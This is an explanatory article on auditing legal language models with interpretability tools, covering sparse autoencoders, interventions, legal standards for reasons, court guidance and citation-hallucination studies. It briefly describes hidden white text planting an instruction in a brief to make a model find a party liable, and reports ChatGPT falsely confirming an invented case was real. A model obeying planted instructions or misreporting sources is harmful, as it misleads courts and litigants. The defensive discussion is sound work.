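# Using interpretability tools to audit language models in legal reasoning

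## Language models in legal work and how their internals are read

Interpretability research studies how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. It has become relevant to law because lawyers, litigants and some courts now ask language models legal questions. These models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). An auditor wants to know what a model's answer depended on and whether that dependence was acceptable.

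In a hypothetical case, a company sues a former salesman for taking a customer list to a competitor. A judge's clerk gives the filings to a language model and asks whether the salesman is liable for misusing a trade secret. The model outputs "liable", followed by two paragraphs explaining that the salesman had signed a confidentiality agreement and that the company kept the list behind a password. The salesman's lawyer asks what the answer was based on. It may have been based on the agreement, on the word "stole", which appears eleven times in the company's brief, or only on a tendency of plaintiffs to win in the model's training text. The two paragraphs could read the same in all of these cases.

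### Who uses legal language models

AI use is now common among practising lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) found that 83% of its more than 700 survey respondents used AI at work. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) put weekly use at law firms at 70%. The share of law-firm attorneys who use it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The main uses were legal research, correspondence, and writing and summarising documents.

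Judges are more hesitant. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges and got 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The 60% is a rough figure, because fewer than one in four judges answered and those interested in AI may have been more likely to. Legal research was again the main use. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges also trying the tools on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings.

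A few courts are testing something close to the invented clerk. In Los Angeles County, six judges and their research attorneys use a tool from Learned Hand to research law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The court says it tests the tool on motions it has already decided, though the contract also allows live cases. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document, so a party in the salesman's position might never learn that a model was involved. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* announced AI legal assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court, with controlled trials to come first.

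To build most of these products, a vendor takes a general-purpose model from another company and adds search over a legal database, so that the model receives statutes and cases along with the question. Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CoCounsel Legal is the latest version of an assistant that, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), has a million professional users. It runs on Anthropic's software for building agents and searches the publisher's Westlaw database. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, 2026) reports 58% and 64% accuracy for two commercial tools on surveys of statutes, so search does not guarantee a right answer. One exception to this pattern is the model described in Thomson Reuters' *Meet Thomson*, which the publisher trained itself, starting from an open-source model, and so far uses only to review documents in bulk.

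How a legal product is built affects how it can be audited. An interpretability tool needs the numbers that the general-purpose model computes while producing an answer. In most products, those numbers are held by the model's supplier, which may have no dealings with the court.

### Three things that people call an explanation

A vendor asked to explain the answer about the salesman would probably point to the model's written reasoning, meaning the steps or justification that a model writes out before or with its answer. Thomson Reuters (2026) advertises that lawyers can watch the CoCounsel agent's reasoning "as it unfolds". Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, says in KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) that judges can verify for themselves where things come from. Written reasoning and sources both help a reader check whether an argument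 holds up. But the process that produced the answer "liable" also produced the written reasoning, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasoning describes it accurately. Similarly, a judge can use a citation to confirm that a source supports a sentence, but not to tell whether the answer would have been different without that source.

An auditor can also ignore the model's reasons and experiment on the input, for example by deleting the confidentiality agreement from the filings and checking whether "liable" becomes less probable. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, do this systematically. LIME makes many small changes to one input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP uses game theory to calculate each part's contribution from many combinations of parts. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that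 both methods often treat the parts of an input as independent. That is a poor assumption for a case file, where facts tend to occur together (a company that makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements probably locks up its customer lists too). Even a flawless result would show only that the agreement affected the output, not whether the model had computed something like "this man owed a duty of secrecy" or had merely reacted to the word "confidential" at the top of a page.

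The remaining candidate is the internal features that carry the computation, and the attempt to read them is called mechanistic interpretability. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that researchers coined the term to distinguish this work from methods that looked only at inputs and outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace input methods to the question of why a model made one decision, and mechanistic work to the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. The salesman's lawyer is asking about one decision. A feature that matters across a thousand trade-secret cases may have had no effect in this one, so a general finding about the model still has to be checked on the answer in dispute.

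None of these objects is automatically a faithful explanation, meaning one that states what the output depended on rather than one that merely sounds right.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. When the model processes the word "agreement" in the salesman's file, it computes one activation for the word at the first layer, another at the second, and so on. Each layer adds to the numbers it receives from the layer below, and the activation at the top layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

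Researchers who looked at single neurons, the individual units that produce the numbers in the list, found some that respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. A number in the list may therefore not have a single meaning. The usual explanation is that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of many neurons for each one. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. They treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as a confidentiality agreement. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is active.

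One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. Suppose lawyers mark which of several hundred case summaries contain some legal factor, a typical fact pattern that favours one side in a kind of dispute. A researcher runs the summaries through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the marked cases and low for the others. If the probe then sorts new cases correctly, information about the factor is present at that layer.

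Finding information in a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí compare a probe to a thermometer, whose reading does not show what effect the heat has. The activations may well encode the existence of an agreement while the model outputs "liable" for some other reason.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few features out of a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary along the way. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the steps. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by the direction of its feature and adds everything to a fixed list of numbers, the bias:

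activation ≈ bias + (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + …

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to keep the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = (squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The squared error penalises a bad copy. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once, and λ is a number that the researcher chooses to set the balance between the two. Without the penalty, Shu and colleagues note, the network could reproduce its training data without separating anything into meaningful parts. (Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.)

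Two numbers and three features are enough to see how this works. Say that the activation at the word "agreement" is (2.4, 2.9), that the bias is (0.5, 0.5), and that the dictionary holds the directions "contract" (1, 0), "secrecy" (0, 1) and "confidentiality agreement" (0.6, 0.8). Here are two ways to describe the activation:

| Active features and strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.001 |
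|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidentiality agreement 3 | (2.3, 2.9) | 0.01 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.013 |
| contract 1.9, secrecy 2.4 | (2.4, 2.9) | 0 | 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.0043 |

At λ = 0.1 the single feature has the lower loss, although its copy is slightly off, while at λ = 0.001 the exact copy has the lower loss. So two researchers studying the same activation from the same model and sentence could correctly report different results, one finding the confidentiality-agreement feature active at strength 3 and the other finding it inactive. In real training λ affects the whole dictionary, which leaves even more room for such differences than in the toy example. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe how one concept can be spread over several features, and caution against treating an inactive feature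 as proof that the information is missing.

An autoencoder produces numbered directions, or features, which people or another language model then label with names such as "confidentiality agreement". They usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and summarise what those passages have in common. They can also list the words that the feature makes more probable in the output. Names produced by either method are guesses. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models (2026)* proposes treating automatic names as hypotheses and testing them on fresh examples, altered prompts and interventions.

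Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, picked out features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few tokens associated with those features into passages that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features. A feature labeled "breach of duty" could likewise track the word "breach" rather than the legal concept.

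### Interventions and circuits

To find out whether a feature affected the output, a researcher has to perform an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation to see whether the output changes. In the toy example, removing the confidentiality-agreement feature means subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2.4, 2.9), which leaves (0.6, 0.5). The model continues computing from the altered activation, and the researcher compares the new probability of "liable" with the old one.

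The subtraction keeps the 0.1 that the autoencoder failed to capture. It would be easier to feed the model the autoencoder's copy with the feature switched off, which here is just the bias, (0.5, 0.5), but that would discard the 0.1. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the measured effect would then mix the removal of the feature with copying error.

Besides removal, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation with one from a different input, for instance the same file without the agreement. Steering, another option, adds a chosen direction to an activation to push the output one way. It can control a model effectively, but forcing a model to write "liable" is weak evidence about why it wrote "liable" without steering.

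A circuit is a set of model components and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. The standard example, which Rai and colleagues also use, is a circuit in a small model that continues repeated text. In their example, "Mr Dursley" appears once in the text, and later the text reaches "Mr D". One component has recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A later component uses that record to find "urs" and raise its probability as the next token. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling everything else in the model and checking that the behaviour remains. Deciding liability is far more complex than copying a name, and presumably draws on many such mechanisms at once.

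### What makes an examination an audit

Feature-level evidence is any claim about why a model gave an output that rests on the model's features, probes or circuits. Collecting such evidence counts as an audit only if the model is examined against a stated standard and someone else could repeat the examination. Browsing a model's features until something interesting turns up can be good research, but it isn't an audit, because there is no standard to pass or fail and a second person may well stop somewhere else.

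A standard for the salesman's case might require that removing the agreement feature lower the probability of "liable" more than removing an unrelated feature of similar size does. To repeat the test, a second examiner would need the exact model version, the layer, the dictionary, the rule for choosing the feature and the details of the comparison.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, offers a useful three-level scale for interpretability results. The paper concerns workplace monitoring, where a model flags days on which an employee's computer activity looks unusual and an analyst decides whether to investigate. A feature is *associated* with misconduct if it is more active on days when misconduct occurred. The model *depends* on the feature if changing it changes the model's predictions. An explanation is *supported* only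 if that dependence is specific to the behaviour at issue and holds up in the comparisons that the auditor declared.

On simulated company logs, Angdembay removed five features that an explanation had singled out, and the model's predictions of employee activity got worse on days of misconduct. The model therefore did depend on those features. But its predictions got even worse on matched ordinary days, which means that the features contributed to its predictions generally and did not explain what was special about the misconduct. In a related analysis, changing the comparison group of employees replaced much of the list of features. Angdembay concludes that auditors should disclose whom they compared against and fix in advance how they measure the similarity between a removal and its control. The salesman's lawyer would have reason to ask that the choice of λ, the comparison cases and the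 control edit be recorded before anyone runs the test on the client's file.

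## What counts as an explanation in law

The salesman's lawyer wants to know what the answer "liable" was based on. That request can mean four things, and a reply that fully satisfies one may be useless for another.

The lawyer may want a justification, meaning the facts and rules that support the result. Briefs and judgments mostly give justifications: the salesman signed an agreement, the company kept the list secret, and the statute forbids taking such a list, so he is liable. The strength of that argument does not depend on who wrote it or how they arrived at it.

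A causal explanation states what produced the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set strict conditions for causal explanations in mechanistic interpretability. The explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a continuous chain from cause to output, and yield predictions that could turn out false. "The agreement created a duty of secrecy" may be excellent legal reasoning without meeting any of these conditions. But a lawyer would want an explanation to cover more than the network. If a legal product's search component never fetched the one precedent that helps the salesman, that failure is among the causes of the answer, and someone who studied only the model's features would miss it.

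Someone who only wants to challenge a result can often manage with less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man objected to his sentence because the judge had consulted a risk score from a commercial program with a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the personal information that went into the score. He had some information for contesting the score, in other words, and no causal account of it. (Data protection law and the EU AI Act also give some people rights to information about automated decisions.)

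The lawyer might also settle for evidence that a responsible person verified the answer before anyone relied on it. This evidence shows what the person did, but the answer could still be wrong.

Suppose that the agreement is genuine, the list was secret and the model stated the law correctly. Suppose also that a tester replaces "stole" with "took" throughout the company's brief and the answer changes to "not liable", while deleting the agreement changes nothing. Here is what the lawyer could receive, and what each item would be good for:

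| What the lawyer receives | Justification | Causal account | Information for contesting | Proof of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's two paragraphs about the agreement and the password | Yes | No | In part: the salesman can dispute the agreement, but won't learn about "stole" | No |
| The result of the word swap | No | In part | Yes | No |
| A list of numbered features and their measured effects on "liable" | No | Yes, if the tests are sound | Hardly, until someone works out what the features respond to | No |
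| A signed note that the clerk read the filings and looked up every case | No | No | No | Yes |

The salesman may well deserve to lose, and the two paragraphs contain a sound argument for liability that a judge could adopt. But they give a false account of what produced the answer. The clerk's check would not reveal this, because the filings and the cases contain no errors.

Feature-level evidence explains what inside the model caused its answer. It helps a litigant contest that answer only after someone has translated the evidence into facts about the case. It can also count as proof that someone checked the answer, but only under a rule that treats testing the model, and not just reading its output, as part of the check.

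### Why judges give reasons

English judges must give the parties reasons for their decisions, and the Court of Appeal can set aside a decision that lacks them. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), a couple sued over the valuation of a flat, and the two sides' experts disagreed about the state of the building. The trial judge preferred the defendants' expert evidence without explaining why, and the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the same court held that a judge need not answer every argument but must identify the issues vital to the result and explain how he or she resolved them. In US federal courts, Rule 52 of the civil rules requires a judge who tries a case without a jury to set out findings of fact and conclusions of law. Juries in both countries normally give no reasons.

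Judges give reasons partly so that their decisions can be appealed. The losing party needs to know which mistake to allege, and the appeal judges need something to examine, which is mostly the text of the judgment. An appeal may succeed if that text misstates the statute, but a rumour that the judge dislikes salesmen will not overturn a sound judgment without evidence of bias.

Reasons also keep decisions consistent, because later judges apply them to similar cases and lawyers use them to advise clients. For this purpose, it hardly matters what persuaded the first judge. Later judges can follow a passage about confidentiality agreements even if its author decided the case because of the salesman's manner in the witness box.

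Appeal and consistency can work with a good justification alone, but the respect that a court owes the parties seems to require that the justification also be, at least roughly, the true account of what caused the decision. The salesman put forward arguments and is entitled to a reply to them. If the judge decided against him because of his accent and then wrote an impeccable passage about the agreement, the salesman would still have a real grievance.

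The Court of Appeal gave the further reason in *Flannery* that having to explain a decision concentrates the judge's mind, which makes the decision more likely to follow from the evidence. This assumes that writing the reasons can change the result. Researchers have to test whether the same is true of a model's written reasoning.

### What lawyers owe when they rely on a model

Lawyers who use a language model still have their ordinary duties of competence (knowing enough to do the work properly), candour (not misleading the court) and supervision (answering for the work of juniors and assistants). The American Bar Association applied these duties to language models in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form.

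Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand what a particular tool can and cannot do, but need not be an expert. How much the lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of many contracts, for example, need not read them all if he or she has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. Lawyers must check citations and correct errors before filing anything, and managers must set policies and train staff. A lawyer must also consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision, for example when the lawyer uses it to estimate how a lawsuit will end. If the salesman's own lawyer used a model's forecast to advise him to settle, the lawyer would have to tell him that a model was involved, but nobody would have to explain to him how the model arrived at the forecast.

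The contracts example is the closest the opinion comes to an audit, and it concerns only outputs. A sample can show that a tool is usually right, but it gives little warning of errors in cases that differ from the sample in ways the lawyer did not think of.

Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules requires lawyers to sign the documents they present to the court. A lawyer who presents one certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that the legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have or are likely to have support in evidence. The court can penalise a lawyer who breaks the rule. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said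 yes, but questioning the model about its own output was no substitute for looking the case up. Rule 11 does not restrict where an argument comes from, so a lawyer who gets a good argument from a model, checks it and signs the document has complied.

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A pupil barrister in this homelessness claim cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI for her research, but later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports and the National Archives database, before using them in their professional work. They have the same responsibility when they rely on a trainee's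 work.

The barrister's defence turned on the difference between a justification and the other things that a court may want. She argued that the legal principles were sound and that genuine cases supported them, and her side compared the false citations to a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The High Court replied that this "entirely misses the point". A citation is itself a statement to the court that a named judge decided a particular thing, and that statement was false whatever the merits of the principle. (The contents of the tin were not right either. The barrister had written that the council was under a duty to house the claimant while it reviewed his case, whereas the statute provides that it "may" do so.)

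In the same judgment, the court came close to demanding a causal account, though about the lawyer rather than the model. In deciding on a penalty, a court will consider whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation of how the false material got there. The barrister could not do this. On a senior colleague's advice, she had deleted the list of cases she said she had worked from. The judges found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any. An earlier judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. A lawyer who relies on a model therefore has good reason to keep the prompts and outputs, even if no rule yet requires a record of the model's activations.

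For some documents, where the words came from matters as much as whether they are right. In early 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, proposed that lawyers should declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted transcription and spell checking. The council saw no need for a declaration on legal arguments that carry the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. It later recommended that the court should learn of any AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Treating witness statements differently from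 legal arguments makes sense because a judge can assess an argument by reading it, but a witness statement has value only if it comes from the witness's memory.

### What courts expect of judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges in England and Wales. Judges must have a basic understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations before using it, check its output, and always read the underlying documents. The guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, but they generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The judge in the salesman's case could therefore start from the model's answer, check it, and write a sound judgment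 without mentioning the model.

A newer document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026), covers how the courts adopt such tools. Its main rule, quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026), is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Pilot projects have measured how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement also bars AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing the judge's own reasoning, and a steering group vets new tools for legal, ethical and security problems before courts can use them.

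The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, sets different expectations for judges and courts that use AI. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that an individual judge's use of AI will typically need no more disclosure than the use of a law clerk or a spelling checker. Courts, however, should be prepared to explain how they evaluated and approved their AI systems, what the systems do and who oversees them. Such an explanation would show that the court had checked the system as a whole. Feature-level evidence would fit most easily into this part of the existing guidance. A court could include a test of the model's internals in its evaluation, although the passage that Mach quotes does not require one.

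Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, adopted common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI in September 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI*). Judges will vary in how well they can follow such guidance. In Australia, a Federal Court judge complained of a "lack of uniformity" in what members of courts and tribunals understand about the technology and its risks (Neilson, 2026, *‘Lack of uniformity’*).

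Nothing in these rules for lawyers and judges requires anyone to know what happens inside a model. They call for a justification that holds up and for a person who has checked it. Two warnings in the English guidance, however, concern problems that such a check can easily miss. One is bias from training data, which judges should bear in mind and correct. A single biased answer may look perfectly normal, because bias shows up as a pattern over many cases. The other is "white text", meaning words that a computer reads but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. Suppose the company's brief contains a hidden instruction to find the salesman liable. The clerk could read every visible word, look up every case, find the argument sound and still pass on an answer that the company had planted. (Ordinary software can search a file for hidden text, so nobody needs a sparse autoencoder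 to catch this particular trick.)

### The comparison with human judges

A serious objection to any audit of a model's internals for legal purposes is that human judges do not always decide for the reasons they give, and the legal system accepts this. On this view, if a good justification is enough from a judge, it should be enough from a model, and anyone can assess a justification by reading it, without examining the model's internals.

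Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that judges decide by a "hunch" and that the reasoning comes afterwards, in the opinion. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, reports experiments on 167 US federal magistrate judges. In one, the judges read about an injured man and stated how much compensation they would award. Some first had to rule on a meritless motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. A judge influenced in this way would be very unlikely to cite the motion as a reason for the lower award in a written opinion.

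Courts usually refuse to look behind the stated reasons for a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a government minister about how he had reached a decision, and pointed out that nobody could question a judge that way. The English and Canadian guidance on AI also leaves a judge's preparation private.

The refusal to look behind stated reasons has exceptions. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), a Black defendant had challenged the prosecutors' removal of every Black candidate from his jury, and the prosecutors had given reasons that did not mention race. Years later he obtained their notes, in which someone had highlighted the Black candidates' names. The Supreme Court compared the notes with the stated reasons and ruled for him. When the law forbids a motive and there is evidence of it, a plausible justification is not enough. Courts generally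 leave judges' thinking unexamined, partly to protect their independence and partly because no one can observe it directly. Neither reason applies to a model, which has no judicial independence to protect and whose activations researchers can at least partly examine.

Defenders of a stricter standard for models also point out that judges are answerable. Judges take an oath, sign their decisions and can face discipline. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports the retired UK Supreme Court justice's view that judging is a fundamentally human role. The argument from accountability is strong against letting a model decide cases, but much weaker against a judge who uses a model and signs the result, because that judge remains fully accountable under the English position statement. In practice, though, the judge may be answering for an influence that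 he or she had no way to notice.

Judges can also be questioned and reviewed, but this mostly fails to show that their reasons are more trustworthy than a model's. Lawyers can respond to a judge's doubts during the hearing, and after *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* an appeal court can invite the trial judge to supply missing reasons. But the judge's later explanation may be as much of a rationalisation as the original one, and a model is in some ways easier to question. A tester can run the salesman's case a thousand times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human being. The argument about questioning and review has more force for work that no court reviews, such as a lawyer's advice, taken from a model, that a client has no case worth bringing.

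The most persuasive reply concerns scale. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trade-secret cases are so close that a competent lawyer could write a sound justification for either side. Without any bias these would split 50 to 50, but a model's sensitivity to words like "stole" makes the split 70 to 30 in favour of the companies. Twenty people then lose because of their opponents' vocabulary. Because their cases were close, all twenty receive a justification that would survive a careful check. If fifty judges heard two of these cases each, their habits would probably differ and partly cancel out, and an appeal would go to other people. But a few developers' models underlie most legal products, so the trial judge, the appeal judge and both sides' lawyers could all be consulting a model with the same habit.

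Models differ from people here only in degree. The magistrate judges in the experiment also shared a habit, and the researchers found it by comparing the awards of two groups. The same kind of test can work for a model, without examining its internals. A tester who suspects that the word "stole" affects the model's answers can swap it in a few hundred files and count how many answers change. Scale is therefore a good reason to audit models across many cases, but it is a reason to examine their internals only where such tests fall short, for instance because nobody has guessed which word to swap.

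## How language models fail at legal tasks

How much a lawyer or court needs to know about a model's internals depends on which of its mistakes they could catch without that knowledge. In the salesman's case, the model could cite a decision that does not exist, cite a real decision for something the judge never held, or rely on a decision that a higher court has since overturned. It could also state the law correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the salesman, or reach a defensible conclusion because of something that should not count, such as his sex. Each of these mistakes requires a different check.

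### Invented authorities

An invented case is the easiest mistake to prove. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, invented citations. They took real court filings that contained invented citations, worked out 92 prompts that might have produced them, and gave every prompt to every model. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the volume and page number.

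About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models failed this test, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024. But the rate for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a falling rate would not necessarily mean fewer false citations. (A brief with 30 citations and a 2% error rate contains as many false citations, on average, as a brief with 10 citations and a 6% rate.) Newer models also cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

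UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that legal research tools that search a database before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a Stanford test published in 2025. These figures include false statements about real cases. Vendors have changed their products since the test.

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,598 by 9 June 2026, including 1,115 from the United States and 59 from the UK (Law Gazette, 2026). The newest count, from 23 November 2026, is 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of these cases involve people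 representing themselves, but *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 show the number of such filings falling from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Liu and colleagues describe the number as growing steadily, but they plotted a running total, which can't fall. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". It is hard to say whether he is right, because the list leaves out every false citation that no judge noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

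### Real authorities, wrongly described

In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer responsible admitted the next day to revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the correction removed the quotation marks but left in place the false descriptions of real cases.

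To see whether AI can catch such mistakes, Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors that courts had complained about into five types. They then took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. To create a misquotation, for example, they replaced one or two words with synonyms. They added 300 answers from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study by Dahl and colleagues in which models had to state what a case decided. Liu and colleagues checked these answers by hand and found only 42 correct. The 1,300 passages contain 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them wrong.

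The study ran several models as agents, which could take many steps and use tools, including searches of CourtListener and the web. The table shows how many of the planted errors two of these systems found: GPT-5 in the study's own agent software, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a commercial agent product.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
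| Non-existent citation | No case has that volume and page number | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | The name and the volume and page number belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed content | The case does not support the statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

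Claude Code nevertheless had the best overall score, because it raised fewer false alarms. Of the passages it flagged, 76.1% were really wrong (its precision), and it flagged 62.8% of all the wrong passages (its recall). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.761 × 0.628 / (0.761 + 0.628) = 0.688

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%, which gives an F1 score of 55.0%. A lawyer using it would have to check about three false alarms for every two real errors. The ratio would probably be worse for an ordinary brief, because far fewer than a quarter of its citations are wrong. Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of the 132 correct citations that were missing from it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two thirds. GPT-5 also found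 more than ten typing errors that had gone unnoticed in the original briefs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that misdescribed content is the hardest error to detect. Their figures show that wrong page numbers are even harder, but that is because the page numbers of many opinions are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis. Misdescribed content is hard to detect even when the checker has the full opinion. A non-existent case has no match in the database, and a false quotation has no match in the opinion, but a false description may share nearly all its words with a true one. In one planted example, the original brief stated that certain rules could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge. The altered version states that private policies cannot support such a claim under Kansas law. To reject it, a checker has to find the relevant passage, understand it, and decide that the difference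 matters. GPT-5 spent 37.3% of its steps searching within opinions it had already found, while the weakest model spent 14.9% of its steps on this and nearly half on looking up citations.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested only how well models read a decision. They gave each of seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and one short claim about it, written like the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation ("holding that…"). The model had to decide whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. Demir and Canbaz generated 3,396 claims from 85 decisions and made the false ones by changing true ones, for instance by reversing the outcome, attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or adding a procedural detail that the decision does not mention.

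The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly, although the researchers had also used it to build the test, which may have helped it. That is much better than the detection rates in the study by Liu and colleagues, presumably because here the model already had the right document and only one sentence to check. Across the seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted were marked as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that it did not address. The weakest model, Llama 3.3, marked 48.8% of the unaddressed claims as supported. The models did worst on claims that the decision had discussed some plausible precedent that it never mentions. Models are apparently less reliable at rejecting a claim that merely sounds like good law than one that conflicts with the text.

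Some of these errors are debatable. One claim said an appeal concerned a driver who left the scene of a personal injury accident, but the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. The researchers labelled the claim unsupported because the decision does not contain those words. Many lawyers would agree with the models that accepted it, since a reader can look up what the section prohibits. Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, so a second model would catch many of the first one's mistakes.

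### Law that is no longer valid

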